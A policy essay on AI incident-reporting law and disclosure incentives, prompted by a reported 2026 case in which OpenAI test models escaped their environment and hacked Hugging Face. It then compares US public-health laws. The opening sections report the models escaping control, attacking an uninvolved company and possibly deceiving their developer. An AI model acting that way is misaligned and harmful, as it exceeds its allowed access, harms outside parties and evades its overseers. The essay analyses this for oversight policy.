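In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. According to Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, this was the first publicly known case of AI models attacking an uninvolved company entirely on their own.

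Both companies spoke voluntarily. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's models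 may have deceived the company, and nobody had designed the test to produce a real attack. But the incident injured no one and cost little money, so it is hard to show that it demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena object that these conditions are circular. Often only an investigation can show whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, yet the developer must know the answer before the law requires it to report.

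Legislators narrowed California's definition through late amendments to SB 53, which limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's 2025 bill would have counted a model's escape even if nobody had yet come to harm, the San Francisco Public Press reported, but the state has since adopted California's definition.

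A broader law might not have made the escape public any sooner. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI found no evidence of it until 18 or 19 July. Even a 72-hour deadline would have run until 21 or 22 July, and OpenAI announced the escape on the 21st. A duty to report would have mattered more if OpenAI had preferred to say nothing, or if the law had required more detail than OpenAI chose to give.

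### Why companies and governments don't collect records of harm

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He wanted AI companies to learn from past failures, as airlines and nuclear operators do, and expected companies and governments to build their own incident databases that would connect with his. In June 2026 he tried to explain why they had not (McGregor 2026, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*).

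Companies know the most about their own failures but have reason not to write them down. A person who sues over an injury has to prove harm and can demand the company's internal records, so an honest account of how a product hurt someone would give them much of the evidence they need. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction while roughly two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Instead of such accounts, many companies keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing it as harm.

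Governments could collect the records themselves, but powerful companies will fight the collection of data that might increase their liability. McGregor thinks security data are politically easier to collect. Governments have helped to catalogue software vulnerabilities for decades, and most people accept that this serves both companies and the public. A notice about a security flaw helps a company and its customers defend against an outside attacker, whereas a record of harm presents the company as the cause. He therefore advises governments to start with AI security incidents and expand to other harms later.

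The events of July fit this account fairly well. The hack was a security incident, and both companies disclosed it within days of discovering it. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar escapes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But the distinction is a matter of degree, since companies can also face lawsuits over security breaches. Starting with security would also delay data on some of the harms that worry people most, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm.

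McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This would make each company's products safer, but it would not help competitors, who could go on making the same mistakes.

### Sharing as a game

A simple game shows why companies might all want more sharing and still not share. Suppose each of five firms gains 3 whenever another firm discloses an incident, because it learns to avoid the same failure, and loses 8 when it discloses its own, because of lawsuits and bad publicity. The table shows one firm's result, depending on how many of the other four disclose.

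| Other firms that disclose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This firm discloses | −8 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| This firm stays silent | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Each firm ends up with 4 (4 × 3 − 8) if all five disclose and 0 if none does. Every firm would prefer that all five disclose, but whatever the others do, a firm does better by 8 if it stays silent, so none of them discloses.

A penalty of 9 for silence reverses this. The bottom row becomes −9, −6, −3, 0 and 3, so disclosure is better by 1 in every column. All five firms then disclose, each gets 4, and none incurs the penalty.

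That assumes the government always discovers a silent firm. If it catches only one in five, the fine has to exceed 40 for the expected penalty to exceed 8. Legal protection can lower the fine needed. If a law limits how plaintiffs can use a disclosure and so cuts the firm's loss from 8 to 3, a fine of just over 15 is enough. But protection alone works only if it removes the entire loss, because a firm that loses 3 by disclosing will still prefer silence.

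Firms could also form a club and exclude any member that doesn't disclose its incidents. An excluded firm would gain nothing however many others disclosed, so a firm would do better by disclosing once at least three others did. Four or five firms could sustain such a club without any law, but two or three could not start one. The club would work only if members noticed when one of them hid an incident. They might notice if the same criminals attacked several of them, but probably not if a model misbehaved inside one company's laboratory.

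The gain of 3 depends on the other firms seeing the disclosure. A law that makes firms report to an agency and keeps the reports secret therefore imposes part of the cost without producing the gain.

### What the laws and bills require

| Law or bill | Status | Deadline | What a developer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Mostly incidents that have caused harm |
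| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The same as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Awaits the postponed rules on high-risk systems | 15 days, and less for deaths or major disruption | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
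| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if there is an imminent risk to life | Stolen models, loss of control, some deception and catastrophic harm |
| H.R. 9477 | Introduced in June 2026 | 7 days | Misbehaviour, theft, dangerous capabilities and near misses |
| H.R. 9333 | Introduced in June 2026 | None | Nothing, since reports are voluntary |

Article 73 has little to apply to until the EU's high-risk rules start, which is now set for 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting "without undue delay", depending on the type of incident.

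The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the July incident, because it includes "loss of control" of a model even if nobody is harmed. But it does not define the phrase, so a developer could argue that a brief escape from a test does not qualify. The Act's July text, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more by regulation.

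Arnold and Llerena make the same complaint about the state laws, which require little more than a date and a short summary. After the July incident, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to update the list of required information and to investigate serious cases, because officials often won't know what to ask until an incident has happened.

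The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), a U.S. House bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, comes closest to this. It would let the Department of Commerce decide which models to cover, issue subpoenas and fine developers up to $2 million a day. Developers would have to report when a model tries to evade human oversight or gains abilities that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. They would also have to report a dangerous incident that was likely to happen and that only luck prevented. People can learn as much from such a near miss as from an accident, and no state law requires developers to report it unless it also fits the narrow deception category.

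H.R. 9333 takes McGregor's more gradual approach. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, agree on definitions with industry and researchers and set up a national database of AI flaws, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*. "Flaw" is a deliberately broad term that covers security holes, accidents and misuse. McGregor likes the bill's focus on definitions and its voluntary start, but he expects a difficult political fight over the terms and thresholds.

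### Who may see a report

None of these laws would routinely publish a developer's report or send it to other developers.

| Law or bill | Who receives the report | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | The governor, legislators and state or federal agencies; the public gets anonymous summaries from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The law leaves any wider release to the state |
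| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The European AI Office | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary | State attorneys general who ask; Congress and the president get anonymous summaries |
| H.R. 9477 | Department of Commerce | Other agencies, four party leaders and six committee chairs in Congress |
| H.R. 9333 | A database run by NIST or an outside body | To be decided, possibly the public |

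California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Officials who share a report must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state (California Governor's Office, 2025), but they have no right to read what developers submit.

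H.R. 9477 offers the clearest liability trade, in which firms accept a duty in return for protection from some lawsuits. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, or demand it in a lawsuit. Victims could still sue, but only with evidence from other sources. In terms of the game, the bill makes disclosure less risky for developers and silence riskier, so it should work better than either change alone.

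Besides protecting developers from lawsuits, the bill would bar federal, state and local governments from using a developer's report to regulate that developer or to penalize it for anything except a reporting violation. Officials could still use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, perhaps by warning other companies. If Commerce received ten reports of the same safety failure from one developer, it could act against an immediate danger but might need separate evidence before imposing an ordinary rule on that company. The FRONTIER Act's section on incident reports has no such restriction, so its reports would be more useful to regulators and more threatening to developers.

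Arnold and Llerena argue for sharing reports widely because most of the burden lies in producing them. That is true of staff time, but lawsuits and embarrassment increase with the number of readers. Their better argument is that in July, academics, rival companies' employees and sceptics worked out in public which facts were missing, which a confidential report to one state office would not have allowed.

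### What developers already share

Frontier developers' main arrangement for sharing this kind of information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempted misuse, and worrying new capabilities. The members choose what to contribute, and outsiders don't see what they share.

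The game predicts a club like this one, with few members who gain directly from one another's warnings and can keep others out. Much of what they share also concerns attackers and misuse, and this is less embarrassing for a developer to disclose than its own mistakes.

Other channels are open to more companies. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, started a scheme in 2024 for companies to exchange anonymized accounts of AI incidents. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center for AI, modelled on the bodies through which banks and power companies warn each other of cyberattacks. After the July 2026 hack, Covino and colleagues saw a need for a further exchange, which large model developers and cloud companies would create with the government's help, to detect and stop AI agents that attack computer systems.

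International promises are weaker. Incident sharing was a main subject of the AI discussions at the 2026 G7 summit, according to Brookings. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that month that the United States, China and two of the forum's members, Google and Meta, had not signed, and that the text sets no deadlines. A signatory that shares no alerts therefore faces no penalty.

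### What legislators and companies did after July

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had been working on it since the June draft and introduced it two days after OpenAI's announcement, so the incident helped publicize the bill rather than create it. Other members of Congress wrote letters, including one from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 31 July about the security of testing environments and making testing more transparent.

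Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked OpenAI for the logs, the detailed records of what its models had done. OpenAI pointed him to a conference presentation, a blog post and studies by outside researchers. In a response published by his office, Casar called this "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs. A single member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over such records.

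Companies pressed for disclosure too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report after completing its review. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law requiring companies to disclose attacks by their agents and publish the traces of what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*.

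On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The proposal would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the July hack, but not a model that escaped without harming anyone outside the developer, or one that sabotaged its own developer's safety tests.

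OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after Newsom signed it, so its request was a considerable change. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's conduct on the bill, welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that an unreleased model can be dangerous. Sceptics replied that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its models were. The request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, when it had little downside for the company and was unlikely to succeed. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure.

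On 31 July, Public Citizen, ARI, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode and dozens of other advocacy groups called for a congressional investigation and legally binding oversight in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (Public Citizen, 2026). Although incident reporting was most prominent in those weeks, the groups only implied it by mentioning transparency and accountability, and never specifically requested a duty to report or publish incidents. They did address preemption, asking Congress to preserve the states' authority to pass stronger rules.

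### Reporting has backers, and publication mostly doesn't

Reports to government, at least modest ones, pass the first two parts of the test for a missing backer. The largest developers want uniform national rules and have accepted incident reports as part of them. A short confidential report is almost no burden for such a company. Advocacy groups also support reporting, since Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53.

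That support has partly survived legislative bargaining. California's legislature kept the reporting duty when it removed audits from the same bill, but it defined incidents so narrowly that the duty did not cover the most notable AI incident of the following year. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act combines the duty with preemption of state law, which most safety groups oppose. Moran's bill would require much broader reporting and does not depend on the FRONTIER Act, but he has so far promoted it without a visible campaign behind him.

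Developers don't need a campaign to get them to share information about outside attackers. Frontier developers are what Olson called an intermediate group, few enough to notice one another's contributions, and they can share by contract. A law might still help them, for instance by waiving antitrust rules for discussions of safety. But no firm gains by committing to disclose its own failures to its rivals, and no advocacy group appears to rank such disclosure among its main demands. None of the 2026 bargains has tested it either. Quiver Quantitative lists no company lobbying on H.R. 9333, the bill that would do most to build a shared database, although lobbying reports can arrive late.

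The most plausible commercial backers of publication are companies that other firms' AI agents might attack. Delangue's demand shows that one such company cares about it. But a victim can often get the details privately, as Hugging Face could by working with OpenAI on the response, and a company that hasn't been attacked has little reason to pay for a campaign. Rival developers want to read about OpenAI's incident without publishing their own, as the game predicts.

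Researchers would be the main users of published reports, but they have little money for lobbying. Even McGregor, who has run a public database for years, now recommends that companies start with internal records and that governments start with security data.

Publication is also the requirement most easily bargained away. When California's legislators amended SB 53, they replaced public disclosure of developers' risk assessments of internally used models with confidential summaries sent to the state. In H.R. 9477, secrecy is one of the concessions made in exchange for broader reporting. A sponsor who needs developers to accept a duty to report can offer them confidentiality, and no organized group has yet made that concession politically difficult.

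## How did public-health measures without a strong lobby become law?

Sponsors of incident-reporting bills tend to offer developers confidentiality, and American public-health law has a long record of such concessions. Between 1962 and 2005, Congress passed five laws whose benefits were spread thinly or fell on scattered people who were hard to organize. Four of them had organized supporters with a good deal to gain by the time they passed. Only the 1962 requirement that drug makers prove their drugs work came close to passing without such support. These examples include only measures that passed, so they can show how such measures become law but not how often.

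| Law | What it does | Main organized support |
|---|---|---|
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | Makes companies prove that a new drug works | A Senate subcommittee and the health department |
| Orphan Drug Act, 1983 | Rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases | Patient groups, later joined by generic drug makers |
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Compensates injured children and makes doctors report certain reactions | Parents and vaccine makers |
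| Toxics Release Inventory, 1986 | Makes factories disclose their releases of toxic chemicals | Environmental groups |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act, 2005 | Protects voluntary reports of medical errors from use in lawsuits | The main hospital accreditor and other health-care groups |

### Proof that drugs work, 1962

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States without showing that it worked. Congress had passed the existing drug law in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed 107 people. Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, describes its gaps. Companies had to test new drugs for safety, but approval was automatic unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected by a deadline. If officials thought a safe drug was useless, they had to prove it themselves. A company that learned of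 dangerous side effects after its drug went on sale had no duty to report them.

A requirement to prove that prescription drugs work would benefit everyone who takes them, since patients can rarely tell whether a pill has helped. Drug makers would pay for the trials, though not equally. Time's *Medicine* (1962) predicted that the new law would make little difference to the leading companies, whose standards were already high, but that second-rank companies would face higher costs and some marginal ones might close.

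The leading companies fought the rule because it came in a bill that was also meant to lower their prices. Otherwise they might have welcomed it as a burden on their rivals. Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, had begun hearings on drug prices in 1959, and proof of effectiveness became an issue almost by accident, when a former drug executive remarked that some products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill combined the proof requirement with limits on drug patents. According to MDedge, the bill would have let any company make a patented drug after three years in return for royalties, and denied patents to modified drugs that were not significantly better than the originals.

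Nearly every organized group in the field opposed Kefauver. The drug companies had the support of the American Medical Association and many medical researchers, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian, John Swann. Pharmacists also opposed him, even though he had promised not to investigate them. Higby (2017) explains that prescriptions made up about half of the average drugstore's business by 1960, and that the pharmacy journals ran article after article against him.

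Kefauver had more help inside the government. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), the lawyer who drafted the health department's drug bills recalls that the department was planning a proof-of-effectiveness rule before Kefauver proposed one. But the department had more urgent business. Wilbur Cohen, who managed its legislation, spent early 1961 on education and health insurance for the elderly. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), he says drug patents were "problem number 37" at the time.

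By the spring of 1962, a Senate subcommittee had removed most of the patent provisions, but the rest of the bill was still stuck. President Kennedy asked Cohen to work out a compromise with Kefauver. Cohen refused unless ordered to, because Kefauver's agreement would not win any more votes. He needed the votes of senators close to the drug industry, so he negotiated directly with the industry's lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, in a room next to the committee chairman's office. Kefauver's staff were not there, and Cohen thought Kefauver's chief aide would never have agreed to anything.

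Thalidomide then changed the politics. Doctors in more than 40 countries had prescribed this sedative, and it caused severe birth defects in 8,000 to 10,000 children. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market since 1960 because its maker's evidence of safety was poor. But the company had also given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients. The FDA later identified 17 affected births in the United States, about ten of them from these trials. (Lehnhard gives nine, apparently counting only the trials.)

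That spring, Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had seen the affected children in Europe, told members of Congress about the birth defects. A few newspapers covered the story, and then interest faded. In July, with the bill short of support, Kefauver and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The disaster had been public in Germany since late 1961, but it became a focusing event (a sudden disaster that puts an issue on the political agenda) only when a senator used it to promote his bill.

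Thalidomide was a poor argument for requiring proof of effectiveness. It worked as a sedative, and the 1938 law had been enough to keep it off the market. It exposed instead a lack of control over experimental drugs, which the new law also addressed. The effectiveness rule benefited from the alarm over thalidomide because it was already in the bill.

Kefauver gave up nearly everything he had wanted on prices and patents. In return, the law required companies to supply "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked and to report side effects promptly after it went on sale. It also let the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved on safety alone since 1938. Reviewers examined about 3,400 products, according to the FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. By 1984 they had found about 2,225, or 65%, effective for at least one use. Some of the rest were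 still under review, but a large share of approved medicines had never had good evidence behind them.

This measure had almost no organized champion. The histories of the bill name no patient or consumer group that campaigned on a scale close to the industry's. It did have a Senate subcommittee with its own investigators and three years of hearings, and a department whose lawyers had thought about the problem. These people were already paid by taxpayers, so they did not have to solve Olson's problem of collecting contributions from millions of beneficiaries.

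### Drugs for rare diseases, 1983

The 1962 law also gave companies less reason to develop drugs that few people need. Trials are expensive, and a company may never recover the cost if a drug has only a few thousand users. *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami, 2017) recounts that when the FDA told companies to register the drugs they were already testing, they withdrew a quarter of them. One medical researcher suspected that most of the withdrawn drugs had little commercial value. Doctors and pharmacists began to call such neglected medicines orphans.

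By the early 1980s, 20 to 25 million Americans had one of roughly 5,000 rare diseases, according to Swann's *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*. Each patient had far more at stake than an ordinary buyer of prescription drugs, but some of the diseases affected only about a dozen people. Taxpayers, or anyone who paid for the drugs, would bear the main cost of helping patients.

The first campaigners knew that a treatment existed but could not get it. Melvin Van Woert, a researcher in New York, was making a medicine in his own laboratory for myoclonus, a muscle-jerking disorder, because no company would produce it. He and a patient, Sharon Dobkin, persuaded their representative, Elizabeth Holtzman, to introduce a bill in 1980. The mother of a patient with Tourette syndrome brought a similar complaint to Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee. Abbey Meyers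 of the Tourette Syndrome Association then asked other patient groups whether they had the same trouble. Some replied that nobody had even looked for a treatment for their disease. Waxman's bill, introduced in late 1981, therefore offered rewards for developing new drugs as well as for selling existing ones.

The main lobby for brand-name drug makers, the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, opposed both bills. It argued that the FDA was too slow with all drugs and that rare diseases didn't need a separate law.

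Television helped end the deadlock. Jack Klugman starred in *Quincy, M.E.*, a popular series about a medical examiner. His brother Maurice, who worked on the show and had a rare cancer, saw a small newspaper article about the first hearing. The brothers made an episode about Tourette syndrome, and Jack testified before Congress after it aired in 1981.

Mikami gives more weight to a rivalry within the drug industry. Makers of generic drugs saw that many neglected medicines had no patent, so selling them would suit their business and bring good publicity. They set up an Institute for Orphan Drugs soon after the March 1982 hearing. The brand-name companies were asking Congress for longer patents at the time and needed to look at least as public-spirited as their competitors, so they dropped their opposition. President Reagan signed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983.

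In *Rare Diseases, Drug Development and AIDS*, by contrast, companies lobbied hard for financial incentives in exchange for their support. The two accounts are compatible if the brand-name lobby first resisted any special law and later tried to get the most out of one. Mikami has better evidence on timing because he draws on the hearings, where the lobby was still opposing Waxman's bill months after the bill had offered the incentives.

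Under the sponsors' earlier proposal, the government would have funded a company's trials, and the company would have repaid the money if the drug earned enough. The sponsors gave up repayment, and the final law gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of trials and seven years in which no competitor could sell the same drug for the same disease. Neither the FDA nor the companies liked a plan to approve these drugs on less evidence and watch them more closely afterwards, and Waxman dropped that too.

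For example, suppose trials cost $30 million and the drug would earn $5 million a year until a competitor copied it after two years. Without the incentives, the company would lose $20 million. With them, it earns $35 million over seven years without competition, and the tax credit cuts its share of the trial costs to $15 million, leaving a $20 million profit. Taxpayers cover the other $15 million, and patients and insurers pay higher prices for five more years.

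The measure had moved towards what Wilson calls client politics, with gains concentrated among companies and costs spread over everyone else. In Britain, the health department instead obtained a trials certificate itself in 1978 for a drug for Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder, and worked with a chemical company to produce it. This solved the problem for one drug but did not create an industry with an interest in developing others.

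The FDA approved ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the act. Under the new system it had approved 49 by 1990, or about seven a year, 232 by 2002 and more than 350 by 2010. Some of these drugs would have appeared anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly had been working on human growth hormone since the late 1970s, and applied for orphan status only after Congress extended the seven-year protection to patentable drugs in 1985. The growth of biotechnology must also account for part of the later increase.

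The prices worried even the law's early supporters. Sales of one drug for Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, reached an estimated $120 million in its first ten months, and Meyers told Congress that the act was never meant to help companies develop blockbusters.

The measure had little organized support at first. Two bills were already before Congress when patients formed a national coalition in 1982, initially to follow Waxman's bill. That coalition became the National Organization for Rare Disorders. Companies with a commercial interest in the measure emerged later still, largely because of the bill's terms.

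### A bargain over vaccine injuries, 1986

Vaccines protect millions of children and very rarely injure one severely. Before 1986, a family who believed a vaccine had injured their child could sue the manufacturer, but might wait years and get nothing. A compensation scheme would help those families a great deal. Everyone else would benefit less, from a reliable supply of vaccines and better information about their risks. Manufacturers paid for the old system through lawsuits, but passed much of the cost on to buyers in higher prices.

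Two organized groups, parents and vaccine manufacturers, wanted a change. The parents wanted compensation and safer vaccines, and the manufacturers wanted fewer lawsuits. Parents who believed that the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine had harmed their children founded Dissatisfied Parents Together in 1982, after a television documentary about the vaccine. Davenport notes that the group later became the National Vaccine Information Center.

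The threat of a vaccine shortage led Congress to act. The Supreme Court later set out the figures in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Families filed nine lawsuits over the DTP vaccine between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. *The National Childhood Vaccine Act* attributes talk of a "liability crisis" to industry officials, lawyers and policymakers, and a lawsuit doesn't prove that a vaccine caused an injury. But the manufacturers' departure threatened the vaccine supply whether or not the claims were valid.

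The resulting law was a compromise over liability. A family must bring its claim to a federal compensation program before it can sue. It doesn't have to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong, and for certain listed injuries that appear soon after vaccination, it doesn't have to prove that the vaccine was the cause. A family that rejects the program's decision can still sue, but under rules that favour the manufacturer. Congress passed the act in the last days of its 1985–86 term without funding it. A budget law the next year provided the money through a tax on vaccines, now 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against.

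An oversight report by the U.S. House of Representatives lists the act's purposes as quick and fair compensation, better immunization, and protection of the vaccine supply by shielding manufacturers from liability. *Response to Vaccine Immunity (2020)* concludes that the act did reduce manufacturers' exposure to lawsuits. The compensation program has also given families substantial help, paying more than $5 billion since it opened in 1988, but the House investigation began with their complaints about how the program worked.

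The parents came to think they had given away more than they agreed to. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that families could not sue a manufacturer for failing to design a safer vaccine. The National Vaccine Information Center, whose founders had worked with Congress on the law, called this a "betrayal", Pharmaceutical Processing World reported.

The act also required doctors and other vaccine providers to report certain reactions to the government. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System in 1990 to collect these reports. Anyone can send it a report about any vaccine. It is good at picking up unexpected problems but, like a count of AI incidents, it has no denominator from which to calculate a rate. It also doesn't show how many of the children would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

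The CDC started a second system that year, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, to fill these gaps. It began with four large health plans, which already kept computer records of their members' vaccinations and medical visits. Researchers can use those records to work out a rate as follows:

1. They count the doses of a vaccine that the plans' members received.
2. They search the medical records for a particular illness in a set period after each dose, such as seizures within a week. A case counts whether or not anyone reported it.
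3. They look up how often the same illness occurs without the vaccine, either in similar children or in the same children at other times.
4. They subtract the second rate from the first. Suppose 500 children in a million have a seizure in the week after a dose, and 400 in a million have one in an ordinary week. The vaccine is then associated with 100 extra seizures per million doses, or one in 10,000.

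The Datalink's most useful results come from comparing two ways of giving the same protection. In one study, researchers found that a single injection against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about 4.3 more fever-related seizures per 10,000 doses in one-year-olds than two injections given on the same day, one for measles, mumps and rubella and one for chickenpox. That is about one extra seizure for every 2,300 children, a figure that reports of side effects alone could not have produced.

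The Datalink didn't need a vote in Congress because an existing agency could arrange it with a few organizations that already held the data. The act itself never lacked advocates, since grieving parents and an industry both wanted a solution, and each could block the one the other preferred.

### Disclosing toxic chemicals, 1986

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans wanted to know what the factories near them were storing and releasing, but in most states no law entitled them to find out. Disclosure would benefit nearby residents, workers and local fire departments. Manufacturers would have to compile the figures and deal with the public's reaction.

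Environmental groups pushed for a federal right to know about toxic chemicals. The chemical industry and the Reagan administration lobbied heavily against it, according to Westword's *Informed Decisions*. The House was already considering a requirement to disclose roughly 400 extremely toxic chemicals that could cause another Bhopal. Democrats Bob Edgar of Pennsylvania and Gerry Sikorski of Minnesota proposed extending the requirement to routine emissions that might cause cancer or other illness over many years. Their amendment passed by 212 votes to 211, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*.

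As with thalidomide, the disaster led to a measure that went well beyond preventing a repeat. A list of each factory's routine emissions would not have stopped the leak at Bhopal, but the leak had made it hard to argue that the public had no right to know what a chemical plant released.

The disclosure duty also benefited from being part of a much larger bill, which renewed Superfund, the federal program for cleaning up toxic waste sites. That bill seemed stuck in mid-1986. House and Senate negotiators agreed on a text in early October, and Congress sent it to the president days before adjourning. By then, opponents could have stopped the disclosure duty only by stopping the cleanup money too.

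The House amendment covered businesses of all types, but the final law at first applied only to manufacturers with at least ten employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Companies did not have to reduce their releases, and they could estimate them rather than install new monitors. These limits made the law cheap to comply with, which must have weakened the case against it.

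The first reports were due on 1 July 1988. More than 19,000 factories filed over 74,000 reports, each on one chemical, according to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015). Some companies were embarrassed by their own totals. Monsanto promised that summer to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the figures came out in 1989.

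Factories' reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but it is unclear how much of this the inventory caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and a treaty phased out several chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some reductions may also reflect changes in how companies estimated their own releases. Hamilton's result is better evidence that disclosure mattered, because nothing else about the companies changed that day, but a fall in share prices does not show that the air became cleaner.

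The inventory plainly had a constituency. *Superfund* (1985) shows that the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress on the environment, included the Edgar–Sikorski amendment in its scorecard for the year. This is the kind of priority covered by the second question in the test for a missing backer. A dry duty to publish data can evidently become a leading demand when people connect it with something they already fear, in this case cancer and a nearby factory.

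### Learning from medical errors, 2005

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that preventable medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The authors reached the higher figure by applying a study of New York hospitals to the whole country:

33.6 million admissions × 3.7% with an injury from treatment × 13.6% of those injuries fatal × 58% preventable ≈ 98,000 deaths

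The lower figure came from a similar study in Colorado and Utah. Both studies reviewed samples of patients' records, so the estimate did not depend on hospitals reporting their own mistakes.

Every future hospital patient would gain if hospitals learned from one another's errors, but the doctors and hospitals that reported errors would risk lawsuits and disgrace. The Institute of Medicine recommended a mandatory national reporting system for the most serious cases, to hold hospitals accountable, and voluntary, confidential reporting of lesser errors and near misses.

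The voluntary half had organized support before the report came out. The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits most American hospitals, had been calling for such a law since 1997, according to *JCAHO Update for Infection Control*. It argued that staff would report errors only if they felt safe doing so. It also expected to set up or join one of the organizations that would receive the reports, which gave it an institutional as well as a professional interest in the law.

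The Institute's estimate got enormous publicity, but there was no equivalent of Kelsey or Bhopal, and the deaths it described happened one at a time in thousands of hospitals. Congress took nearly six years to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Health Care Quality* records that the House and Senate passed competing bills in 2003 and 2004 and never reconciled them. In March 2005, senators from both parties reintroduced the Senate's version, and the health committee approved it unanimously the next day. After staff for both parties negotiated changes, the Senate passed the bill on 21 July and the House on 27 July, and President George W. Bush signed it two days later.

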